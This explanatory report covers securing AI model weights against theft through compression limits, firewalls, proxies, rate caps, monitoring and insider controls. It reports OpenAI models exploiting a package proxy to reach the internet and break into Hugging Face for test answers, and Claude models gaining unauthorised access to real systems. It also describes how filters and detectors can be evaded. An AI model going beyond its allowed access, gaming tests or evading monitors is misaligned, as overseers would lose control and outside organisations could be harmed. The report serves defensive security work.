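The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits per weight it scored 48.5%, below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model, which anyone can download. A thief gains little from a stolen model that compression has made worse than that. More retraining might have helped, since the larger model got only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got.

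The paper also suggests that compression beyond 100-fold may be possible, based on how far the compressed weights differed numerically from the originals. Within one family of models, this error shrank as the models got larger. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, it stayed low down to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold compression. The researchers did not fully evaluate the performance of the compressed Llama models, citing limited resources. A low average error is weak evidence that a model still works, because some weights affect the output far more than others and errors can build up from layer to layer.

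Other researchers' tests of the same Llama model are discouraging for a thief. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier methods that used between 2.5 and 3.5 bits per weight. The uncompressed model averaged 79% on a set of standard tests, while the compressed versions averaged between 27% and 61%. Three of the four methods also did worse on the 70-billion-weight model than on the 8-billion-weight version, contrary to the idea that larger models are easier to compress. However, these methods don't use the long retraining that a thief could carry out, and newer methods are better. The paper's own method outperforms all four using one bit per weight.

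Results differ below one bit per weight. In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 49.7% at about 1 bit to 44.7% at 0.8 and 41.0% at 0.55. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports almost no loss between 1.11 and 0.8 bits, but a drop in quality at 0.7. A careful planner might therefore assume that a thief can compress a model to about one bit per weight with a noticeable loss of quality, and treat a tenth of a bit as a guess.

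How much time compression saves depends on how the developer stores the weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file 14 times smaller. If the inference servers already hold the weights at eight bits, the reduction is only sevenfold, and at four bits it is 3.5-fold. The thief also has to compress the weights on the developer's machines before sending anything, and the paper notes that the defender could detect this extra computing.

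### Defences built into the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tests three changes a developer could make to the weights. One is to make them harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so the researchers retrained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for weights that resembled one another. The model became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by the same percentage, a ten-day theft would take 7 to 24 hours longer.

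A developer could also regularly transform the weights in a way that leaves the model's responses the same, as Buck Shlegeris suggested in 2023. Pieces stolen before and after a change would then not fit together. This can help only if the theft lasts longer than the interval between changes. The researchers found that a thief could largely undo the transformation for a single layer with few resources. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so they did not demonstrate the attack on a whole model. They also tried adding noise to the weights. This made the pieces harder to align but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expected a sophisticated thief to filter out the noise.

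The paper favours forensic watermarks, which don't prevent theft but help trace a stolen copy. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre or server where that copy was running. If the copy later turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the message to prove where the model came from and work out where to look for the breach. It could also use the message as evidence in court.

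The researchers preferred this method because it takes little compute and the message withstood further training in their test. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After they trained the marked model on 1.2 million more tokens, fewer than 3% of the message's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

That is an easy test compared with what a thief would do. Repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-weight model took about 800 times as much training, and the paper reports no test of whether the watermark survives heavy compression or deliberate attempts to remove it. The developer also needs the suspect copy's weights to read the message. It could get them if a company published the stolen model, but not if an intelligence agency ran the model on its own computers.

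### Sending the same text in fewer bits

The defender has an advantage in compression because text is much more predictable than weights. Language models predict text, so they are good at compressing it. In a method called arithmetic coding, the sender and the receiver both run the same small language model, and the sender transmits only the information that the model could not predict.

Suppose the response is "It is raining", and treat each word as one token. Start with all the numbers from 0 to 1.

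1. The small model gives "It" a probability of 1/2, so "It" gets half the range, from 0 to 0.5.
2. After "It", the model gives "is" a probability of 1/2. "It is" gets half of the remaining range, say from 0 to 0.25.
3. After "It is", the model gives "raining" a probability of 1/4. The full response gets a quarter of what remains, say from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Every binary fraction that begins 0.0011 lies in this last range, so the sender transmits the four bits 0011. The receiver uses a copy of the model to divide the range in the same way and recovers the three words exactly. The same response would take 48 bits at two bytes per token.

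A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the full response costs about

Σ −log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

In the example, that is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits. Better predictions make the message smaller. If the model had given "raining" a probability of only 1/64, that word would have taken six bits instead of two.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots, using Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, counting about 15 bits for each original token. Ordinary compression programs such as gzip achieved ratios between 0.36 and 0.49 on one set of chat messages. Mistral-7B averaged 0.18 on a different set.

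The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the average ratio fell from 0.18 to 0.09. The ratio for computer code fell most, from 0.28 to 0.10. In practice a program has to choose the adapter, and one given only the user's prompt picked the right topic 55% of the time. The ratio was still 0.10, because even the wrong adapters helped. On Wikipedia articles, adapters lowered the ratio only from 0.176 to 0.148, so a company should measure its own traffic before setting a cap.

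A ratio of 0.10 is about 1.4 bits per token. That is far above the 0.1 bits Greenblatt hoped for, but the customer receives exactly the same text.

The sender and receiver must calculate identical probabilities, which is the main difficulty in practice. Different chips, or different batches of requests on the same chip, can produce slightly different numbers, and one mismatch can garble the rest of the message. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code about every 64 tokens, which adds about 0.125 bits per token, but they still call reliable decoding across different machines an open problem. The company also has to run the small model on both sides of the cap for every response it sends.

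### Shorter answers, and answers in ten bits

A company can compress responses further if the customer does not need the original wording. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. Arithmetic coding alone compressed the original solutions to 0.073 of their size. Rewriting them first reduced this to 0.039, or 0.034 when the researchers took the most compressible of ten attempts. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals but still took up about half as much space once compressed, because the model had removed the stock phrases that were easiest to predict.

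Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether people found the short versions as clear or useful as the longer ones. A student who asked for a worked solution might be worse off with a short version, even if the final answer was right.

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, runs outside the cap and drafts an answer. It then writes ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, Opus answers them from inside, and Haiku revises. In one arithmetic problem, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" meant adding ten times that friend's number. Opus answered no, which identified the mistake. Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to work out what the questions will be, so only the ten answers have to leave, at one bit each. A normal Opus answer to a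 problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, takes about 18,000 bits. The compression ratios ranged from 0.0006 to about 0.004.

The researchers tested the method on problems that Haiku had failed and a larger Claude model had solved. The recovery rate, the share of these problems that Haiku then got right, ranged from 23 to 72% on the easier sets and from 7 to 38% on the harder ones. For comparison, they also had Haiku answer its own questions, without help from Opus.

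| Test set | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME), harder | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP), harder | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
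| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), harder | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from giving Haiku a second chance to check its work. Opus's answers added an average of only about two percentage points across the eight sets. The 72% figure comes from just 12 problems. The paper is inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct answers in these tests. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solution and a judge could end the questions early, recovery was lower on all eight sets.

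*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the researchers' own post, says that question-asking is not ready for production. It often fails, and the customer may receive a wrong answer with no sign of the error. If Haiku misunderstands the whole problem, it may ask ten sensible questions about the wrong approach. If it lacks a fact, yes-or-no answers may never supply it. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. The tests also used problems whose answers a program can check, unlike most requests for advice or writing help.

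Opus could check whether Haiku's revised answer was good enough and, if not, send its own answer using arithmetic coding. This would protect quality but lose much of the extra compression. At a ratio of 0.004, question-asking would stretch a one-day theft to 250 days. If Opus had to send its own answer one time in ten, at a ratio of 0.10, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.014 and the theft would take about 74 days.

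### Days to theft when both sides compress

The next table again uses the base case of a one-terabyte model and one terabyte of text a day, with weights that start at 16 bits each. Its figures are for a developer who lowers the cap to the size of the compressed text and a thief who uses the entire allowance.

| How the developer sends text | Compression ratio | Weights uncompressed | Weights at 1.15 bits each | Weights at 0.1 bits each (performance untested) |
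|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 1.7 hours | 9 minutes |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 9.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| With automatically chosen adapters | 0.10 | 10 days | 17 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Brief rewrite | 0.039 | 26 days | 1.8 days | 3.8 hours |
| Question-asking, if it always worked | 0.004 | 250 days | 18 days | 1.6 days |

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives 1, 5, 10, 20 and 250 days for the uncompressed weights, rounding some figures down. The rows are only roughly comparable because the ratios come from different kinds of text. The brief rewrites, for example, were all solutions to mathematics problems. If the developer stores the weights at eight bits, the times in the last two columns double.

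With adapters, the developer's tenfold saving nearly cancels the thief's 14-fold saving, and the theft takes 17 hours instead of a day, or about a day and a half if the weights start at eight bits. If the developer leaves its text uncompressed, the theft takes less than two hours, or about three and a half if the weights start at eight bits. Lossless text compression is therefore useful mainly because it keeps a capable thief from shortening the theft from days to hours.

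Greenblatt's lifetime cap would require a service like Gemini 4 Neon's API to compress its text more than 20-fold. Brief rewrites would barely achieve that, and a thief who compressed the weights sevenfold could still easily fit them within that output. Only a method like question-asking, if it worked reliably, would bring the total output below the size of the compressed weights.

None of the caps in the table would affect the thief with 200,000 fake accounts, who took only 0.02% of the service's traffic. Compressing the weights still shortens such a theft by the full factor of 14, while compressing the responses may not slow it at all. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a thief could use their methods to pack more secret information into each bit sent out. To stop a patient thief, the developer has to find the hidden data, for example by replaying responses on a trusted machine.

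## Routers, proxies and gateways that decide what may leave

A daily cap on outgoing data applies equally to customers' responses and stolen weights. Other network controls check where data is going and what form it takes, and can block it. If they stop a thief from sending the weights file straight to an outside server, they can force the thief to hide it in ordinary responses, which is much slower.

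Computers split data into packets, usually of up to about 1,500 bytes, so a one-terabyte file takes nearly 700 million of them. Each packet begins with a header that contains the sender's and recipient's addresses and a port number that indicates the type of service. A router reads the recipient's address, looks it up in a table and forwards the packet to the next machine on the route. It can also act as a firewall, which checks each header against a list of rules and drops the packets they forbid. "AI routers" are unrelated products that choose which model answers a prompt.

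### From the server to the edge of the network

A packet from an inference server first has to cross the data centre's internal boundaries. In network segmentation, the operator divides the network into parts and decides which may contact each other. Firewalls between the parts check each packet's source and destination. For example, they might let inference servers contact the gateway and the weight store, but not staff laptops or the machines that build new software. An intruder on an inference server then can't copy the weights to a less protected machine and upload them from there. The firewalls still allow traffic on permitted links, so an intruder who also takes over the gateway can send the weights out through it.

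The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version of this. It puts every system with direct access to protected weights in an isolated area called a weight enclave, where training, inference and fine-tuning happen. When AI models run research experiments, the experimental code runs elsewhere on the network, so a compromised experiment has no direct access to the weights.

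Segmentation is harder inside a training cluster. The chips there exchange enormous amounts of data, and the high-speed links between them have no points where equipment could inspect or block it, according to the think-tank report *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). The operator therefore has to do most of the filtering at the edge of the cluster.

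Packets bound for the internet then reach the outer firewall. A default-deny firewall drops every outgoing connection unless its destination is on an approved list, whereas many office firewalls block only known dangerous sites. Default-deny therefore stops connections to a thief's unapproved server even if the operator doesn't know the server is malicious. An inference server does one job, so its list can be very short. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April.

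A default-deny firewall still passes any kind of data, in any amount, if it is going to an approved address. The list of approved addresses also grows as engineers add destinations for software updates, error reports and backups, and nobody may remember to remove them. A large cloud provider uses the same addresses for many customers, so a rule that allows traffic to its storage service may also allow traffic to the thief's storage account.

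### Proxies

Some machines need to reach more of the internet than a short list of addresses can cover. Researchers' test machines, for example, constantly download software packages. The operator can block their direct connections and make them use a forward proxy, a server that contacts outside sites on their behalf. The proxy can check the site's name, the file requested, which machine sent the request, and whether the request is a download or an upload. It refuses requests that break its rules and logs the rest. A package proxy is a narrower kind that fetches only software packages and keeps copies, so it doesn't download the same package twice.

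Even a permitted download request carries a little data out, because it has to name the file. A larger risk is that the proxy needs internet access, which the firewall allows, so anyone who can make the proxy send arbitrary requests has the same access.

### Inspecting the contents

Firewalls that read only packet headers can't distinguish a model's response to a customer from a piece of the weights. In deep packet inspection, a device reassembles the packets and checks whether their contents follow the expected format. A language model's responses should be text in a fixed structure, so the device can reject a compressed file or an unexpected extra field. The standard US government guidance behind the SL5 draft also suggests rebuilding packet headers, which can remove data hidden in them.

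*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a basic filter that blocks raw weights by looking for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of numbers. The paper calls this filter trivial to deploy but easy to evade, because an attacker can encode the numbers as words. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed measuring each message's perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts its text. Weights encoded as words would usually read as nonsense and have high perplexity. A more careful attacker can hide data in sentences that read naturally, and the first paper concludes that both filters leave a substantial gap.

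Inspecting the format of responses still slows a thief down. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that the defender does this, and therefore limits stolen data to at most a tenth of each response. Without that check, the attacker could fill entire responses with weights and finish at least ten times sooner.

### One response for each request

Customers connect from everywhere, so a list of approved destinations doesn't work for the responses sent to them. The gateway can instead let a message leave the inference server only if it matches an incoming request, a "one-in-one-out" policy that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends.

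The gateway could number each request and log the number with the account that sent the request. It would then release one response per number, to that account only, and discard anything else the server tried to send. An intruder on the server could no longer send data out at will, because someone outside would have to request every piece.

The gateway also has to limit the length of each response, or one short request could release an enormous file. Suppose the limit is a thousand tokens, about 4.5 kilobytes, and a thief can hide data in a tenth of that. Copying an uncompressed model of 3.6 terabytes, the size in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, would then take 8 billion responses, each with a request in the gateway's log.

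Those requests would look like any others, so the gateway would release the responses with the hidden data inside. The one-in-one-out policy therefore works best when operators also check customers' identities and monitor the responses. The paper also recommends sending responses at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to control their length, so that their timing and size reveal less.

### How a token bucket works

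Software can enforce a cap on total outgoing data with the token bucket that Rinberg suggested. The bucket holds permits, and sending a packet uses one permit per byte. The operator chooses the refill rate, r, at which new permits arrive, and the burst size, B, which is the most permits the bucket can hold. If the bucket holds too few permits for a packet, the system delays or drops the packet.

The most data that can leave in t seconds is therefore:

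B + (r × t)

Suppose the refill rate is 10 megabytes per second and the burst size is 36 gigabytes. The bucket is empty at 4:00.

| Period | Customers need | System sends | Permits left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 to 6:00 | 5 megabytes per second | 5 megabytes per second | 36 gigabytes (full) |
| 6:00 to 9:00 | 10 megabytes per second | 10 megabytes per second | 36 gigabytes |
| 9:00 to 10:00 | 20 megabytes per second | 20 megabytes per second | None |
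| 10:00 to 11:00 | 15 megabytes per second | 10 megabytes per second | None, with 18 gigabytes of responses waiting |

The permits saved early in the morning let the service handle twice its normal traffic for an hour, after which some customers have to wait. At most 900 gigabytes can leave in any 24 hours, 864 from new permits and 36 from saved ones. A thief who started with a full bucket and left no permits for customers would need about eleven and a half days to send a ten-terabyte file.

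A large burst size can undo this protection. If the operator set it to ten terabytes so that customers never had to wait, a thief could let the bucket fill and then send the entire file as fast as the connection allowed.

If each of 1,000 servers had its own bucket with these settings, together they could send 900 terabytes a day. Giving each server a thousandth of the allowance would restore the original total, but busy servers would run out while others had unused allowance. One bucket at the servers' shared exit avoids this. It is also harder to tamper with, because an intruder who controls an inference server can switch off a limit that runs on that server.

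Limits on individual accounts have a similar weakness. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, the thief controls 200,000 accounts that each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day. A limit of 300 kilobytes per account would not affect these accounts. If each one received the full 300 kilobytes, the thief would get 60 gigabytes a day, with room for 6 gigabytes of stolen data. The thief could also open more accounts. A cap on the total across all accounts doesn't rise with the number of accounts, although it has to be loose enough for all the real customers.

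### Traffic the filters miss

Companies encrypt most of their internet traffic, so a filter often can't read the contents. The operator can have a proxy decrypt each message, inspect it and encrypt it again, but then has to protect a machine that can read all the traffic. Thieves can also encrypt the stolen data before sending it. Even after the proxy decrypts the message, the data then looks random, as a legitimate encrypted backup would. Requiring a strict format helps, because a filter that accepts only English text can reject random-looking bytes.

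A thief may be able to send weights out through an approved destination that accepts uploads. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a developer who uses valid credentials to copy a full checkpoint to outside cloud storage. If the company uses the same storage provider, a default-deny firewall may let the transfer through.

Backups can make theft even easier. If a company keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on a backup service, a thief who breaks into that service and copies the file only needs to get the decryption key out of the company's network. The key is small enough to fit under any practical cap on outbound data.

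Sites that companies use only for downloads may accept uploads. PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, also lets people publish packages. A proxy can allow downloads from PyPI and block uploads, but only if it can read the requests and its operator has written that rule.

Many data-centre servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. These controllers often have their own network, which may bypass the firewalls that filter ordinary traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of this management layer can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends isolating management networks and giving them the highest level of protection.

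Administrators need to be able to change the rules, but an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials can change them too, by approving a new destination, raising the rate limit or turning off logging. A company can send an alert whenever the rules change and require a second person to approve each change. It can also put the most important limits in hardware that nobody can reconfigure remotely.

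### The flaw in OpenAI's package proxy

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got around its network controls during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The test machines had no direct internet access but could install software through a package proxy on OpenAI's network. Fortune (2026) reported that the proxy was JFrog's Artifactory and that JFrog had since fixed the flaw the models exploited.

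The proxy had internet access so that it could fetch packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models found a way to make it send other requests on their behalf. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's technical report describes how one model tried to reach the internet on 9 July. The outbound network controls blocked its direct connection, so the model instead went through the proxy, which was allowed as an exception for software packages.

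OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Models first used the proxy to reach the internet on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time. In late June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test using the proxy in unintended ways, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy use by the models had made the proxy unavailable, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.

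They rebuilt the proxy, blocked the weakness they had found and removed a credential that many test machines had shared. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July. The models were online again through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuild.

There were other weak points besides the proxy. In May, models had used a service that OpenAI provided so that some research machines could browse the web under controls. They sent requests through it that created a repository on Hugging Face, so the service also let them upload. On 19 July, models with administrator access to a research cluster set up new network equipment in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

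The models were looking for test answers, not stealing weights, and OpenAI describes no transfer of weights out of the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* discusses a model escaping and copying its own weights to an outside server as a possible future scenario.

A cap on the proxy's outgoing data would make that scenario much slower. Package proxies download large files but mostly send short requests, so researchers would barely notice a strict limit. At ten gigabytes a day, a model or thief that controlled the proxy would need 1,000 days to send ten terabytes of weights through it. The cap would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because the commands and credentials an intruder needs are very small.

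### Anthropic's tests were online by mistake

Anthropic checked its own security tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. By September, it had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

Claude could get online without exploiting a flaw, unlike OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's review in July. The earliest incident dated from January, and Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, missed it.

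Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. It wrote that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The most basic check is to try opening an outside website from the test machine. A firewall that blocks too little is easy to overlook because, unlike one that blocks too much, it doesn't stop anyone from working, so staff don't complain.

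These incidents were not weight thefts either. Anthropic said Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the first three, and the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. In the fourth, the model was also trying to complete its assigned exercise. In its August account, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

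### Tools built to keep weights in

Companies sell many firewalls, proxies and gateways, but no one appears to have published tests of one built specifically to stop model weights from leaving a network. A developer can build such controls from ordinary products, but can't tell from those products' general test results how well the combination would protect a terabyte-sized file.

Some of the right features exist in NVIDIA's OpenShell, a default-deny proxy for AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic...* (2026), OpenShell checks both the destination and the program trying to connect, blocks anything the operator has not approved, and logs the reason. NVIDIA claims that no outbound connection can occur without a matching rule, but gives no test results. OpenShell is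 also designed to control what agents do, not to protect weights, and an agent could still upload data to an approved site that accepts it.

The closest tool with published results is the open-source code for *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The paper reports tests on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The code checks responses by recomputing them, so a developer would use it alongside a gateway and firewall.

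The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on calls for exfiltration tests, at a frequency each organisation chooses. An AI developer could run one by creating a file of random numbers as large as its model and trying to send it out from each part of its network. It could then record how much got through, by which route, and how long it took anyone to notice. No AI developer appears to have published results from such a test.

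## Watching traffic and staff for signs of theft

Monitoring looks for behaviour that is unusual for a particular machine or person, such as an engineer's test job that loads the company's best model at night. Unlike a firewall, which applies the same rules to everyone, it can catch a thief who breaks no rule. But most monitoring systems only raise an alarm, so someone still has to decide whether the alarm is real and stop the transfer.

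### Signs at each stage of a theft

A thief first has to read the weights. An inference server normally reads them once, at startup, and then keeps them in memory. Storage systems can log which account read which file and how much of it, so a second full read without a restart stands out. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated thefts at a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. In some, a service read 10 to 30 times its usual volume of data. In others, an employee's personal test job loaded the production checkpoint. Test jobs routinely load checkpoints, so only the combination of person and file is unusual.

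A thief may gather the weights in one place and compress them. Defenders can monitor for very large new files on machines that don't usually hold such files, and for unexplained work on the chips, because heavy compression takes a lot of computing. Stealing the weights directly from a server that already holds them may leave neither sign.

A thief must also send the weights somewhere, and connection logs show when a machine contacts an address for the first time. Cornacchia (2026), in *The Potential of Erroneous Outbound Traffic Analysis to Unveil Silent Internal Anomalies*, examined only failed outgoing connections. On a campus network, these few records revealed long-unnoticed compromised machines, faulty software and remnants of retired systems. Failed connections should be an even clearer warning sign behind a default-deny firewall, since an inference server doesn't need to contact unapproved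 addresses.

Finally, the weights have to leave, and the volume of outgoing data may rise.

### Setting a baseline and a threshold

To recognise an unusual volume, a traffic-profile detector first learns what is normal. It might record how many bytes a link carries in each ten-minute period for several weeks, then calculate the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures usually vary. The z-score of a new figure, x, is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

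z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A common threshold is a z-score of 3. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of innocent periods exceed it. A company that checked 10,000 links every ten minutes would then get about 1,900 false alarms a day.

The baseline also has to allow for the time of day. In Canale's simulation, nightly backups between 1:00 and 4:30 raised traffic between sites to about 30 times its daytime level. Suppose afternoon traffic usually varies by about 20%, and a thief raises it fivefold at 15:00. On the logarithmic scale Canale used, the spike's z-score is about 8 compared with other afternoons, but only about 0.9 compared with all hours, including the backups. Canale's system caught 7 of 14 such spikes with a separate baseline for each hour and 2 of 14 with a single baseline. The single baseline also raised false alarms about the backups.

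A slow attacker can stay below a detection threshold. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026) tested a threshold of three standard deviations against bots that scan industrial systems slowly on purpose, and it caught 2.5% of the bot traffic. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% also flagged 68% of normal traffic. Slow theft poses the same problem, although these bots were not stealing data.

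*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a detector for data hidden in encrypted lookups of website names. One of its rules flags any connection that carries more than 5,000 bytes per second. A machine sending just under that limit could send about 432 megabytes a day and would need more than 60 years to send ten terabytes. A thousand such machines could send the same amount in about 23 days, so the operator also needs a baseline for their combined traffic.

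### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Researchers have tested these methods on very different data. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tried to distinguish file transfers from ordinary browsing on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Besides the simulated company, Canale used two outside datasets. CERT contains simulated records of about 1,000 employees, with 70 insider cases. The other contains real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory over 58 days, during which a test team staged intrusions.

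| Data | Method | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale's simulated company | Hourly volume baselines within a larger system | 29 of 39 bulk transfers | 17 a day for the whole system |
| CERT's simulated insiders | Baselines for each person and device | 89% | 291 a day |
| CERT's simulated insiders | Several weak signals combined | 46–47% | 1.5 to 5.4 a day |
| Los Alamos logins | Baselines for each person and device | 37% | 32,000 a day |
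| I2P traffic | Machine-learning classifier | 93% | 12.6% of legitimate sessions |

None of these data came from an AI data centre. Canale's simulated company is the closest match because it has AI chips and stored checkpoints, but it has only 200 staff, logs every system, and faces about 35 attacks a day. In the I2P test, about two-thirds of the sessions were thefts. If only one session in 1,000 were a theft, the same classifier would raise about 135 false alarms for each correct one.

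The detectors did worst on the Los Alamos data, the only real workplace records in the table. Those records contain just one kind of log, so the detectors couldn't check a suspicious login against other logs. An inference server's traffic is probably steadier than an office's, which should make theft easier to detect. Research clusters should be harder to monitor, since staff constantly start new kinds of experiments.

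Canale added the hourly baselines after an earlier version of the system missed all 39 bulk transfers. The baselines therefore show how well a detector can catch a theft its designer has already thought of. Canale's complete system caught 88% of the kinds of attack used to tune its rules, but only 17% of the kinds Canale wrote later.

### Insiders

An insider may already have permission to read the weights, so fewer of their actions look unusual. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information over 11 months and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. That many pages of text take up only a few megabytes, too little to trigger an alarm based on data volume.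 Weights are far larger, but if an insider sends them to a personal account with the company's own cloud provider, the transfer may also look like a routine backup.

Access logs can show who copied the weights, provided that person can't alter the logs. In 2025, the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly stealing company secrets. Li also allegedly deleted logs to hide the theft, according to SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*. A company can guard against this by immediately copying each log entry to storage that a different team runs and nobody can edit.

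Two-person approval can stop a theft before it starts. The weight store releases a file only after a second employee has approved that particular file, destination and time. This can fail if the two employees work together or if the approver accepts every request. A detector can flag approvals that come much faster than usual. In one of Canale's simulated attacks, the approval came seconds after the request.

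Decoys are fake model files that nobody has a reason to open, so any access is suspicious. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* recommends them for detecting intrusions sooner. They should cause few false alarms once the operator makes exceptions for backup programs and virus scanners, which open every file. They work best against outsiders searching an unfamiliar network, and less well against engineers who use the real weights every day and already know where they are.

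Employers run background checks on staff before hiring and, for sensitive jobs, again later. A check at hiring can't detect an approach that comes later. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that a team searching the room for surveillance equipment found the device, and that OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had taken weights.

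Former OpenAI employees told NDTV that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. RAND recommends restricting access to weights by role, which also leaves fewer people to monitor.

Some of these measures fail if the insider runs the monitoring:

| Measure | Does it still work? |
|---|---|
| Traffic alarms | No. The insider can raise a threshold, add an exception or dismiss the alarm. |
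| Access logs | Only if another team holds copies that the insider can't edit. |
| Two-person approval | Yes, if the weight store enforces it and the insider can't control a second account. |
| Decoy files | Only if someone else chose the decoys and receives the alerts. |
| Vetting | Yes, but it gives no warning of a particular theft. |

### Filters on the content of responses

Other monitoring examines the responses sent to customers. Rules that look for long runs of numbers are easy to evade, and they also flag harmless spreadsheets and code.

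Karvonen's perplexity filter uses a small language model to score everything that leaves the inference servers. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens))

In the earlier example, the small model gave the three words of "It is raining" probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, so the perplexity was about 2.5. If it had given each word a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity would have been 10,000. The filter blocks or flags text whose perplexity is too high.

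Karvonen argued that a thief would struggle to make terabytes of weights read like natural language, and that a small model needs almost no compute compared with the large one it protects. The filter could also check responses after the company had sent them, so customers would not have to wait, but it could then only raise an alarm, not block anything.

Karvonen estimated how much filtering would slow the theft of a two-terabyte model, the size he gave for GPT-4. If one gigabyte a day left unfiltered, a thief who used all of it would need 2,000 days. If the company filtered everything but let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day, the theft would take 20,000 days. The filter could therefore make many mistakes and still be useful. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut these times to about 140 and 1,400 days.

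Both estimates assume that no stolen data passes the filter unflagged. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which Karvonen later co-wrote, rejects that assumption because a thief can encode data in the choice between ordinary words and keep the perplexity low. If the service sends one terabyte a day, and a thief can intercept all of it and hide data in a tenth of it, the thief could steal the two-terabyte model in 20 days without triggering the filter.

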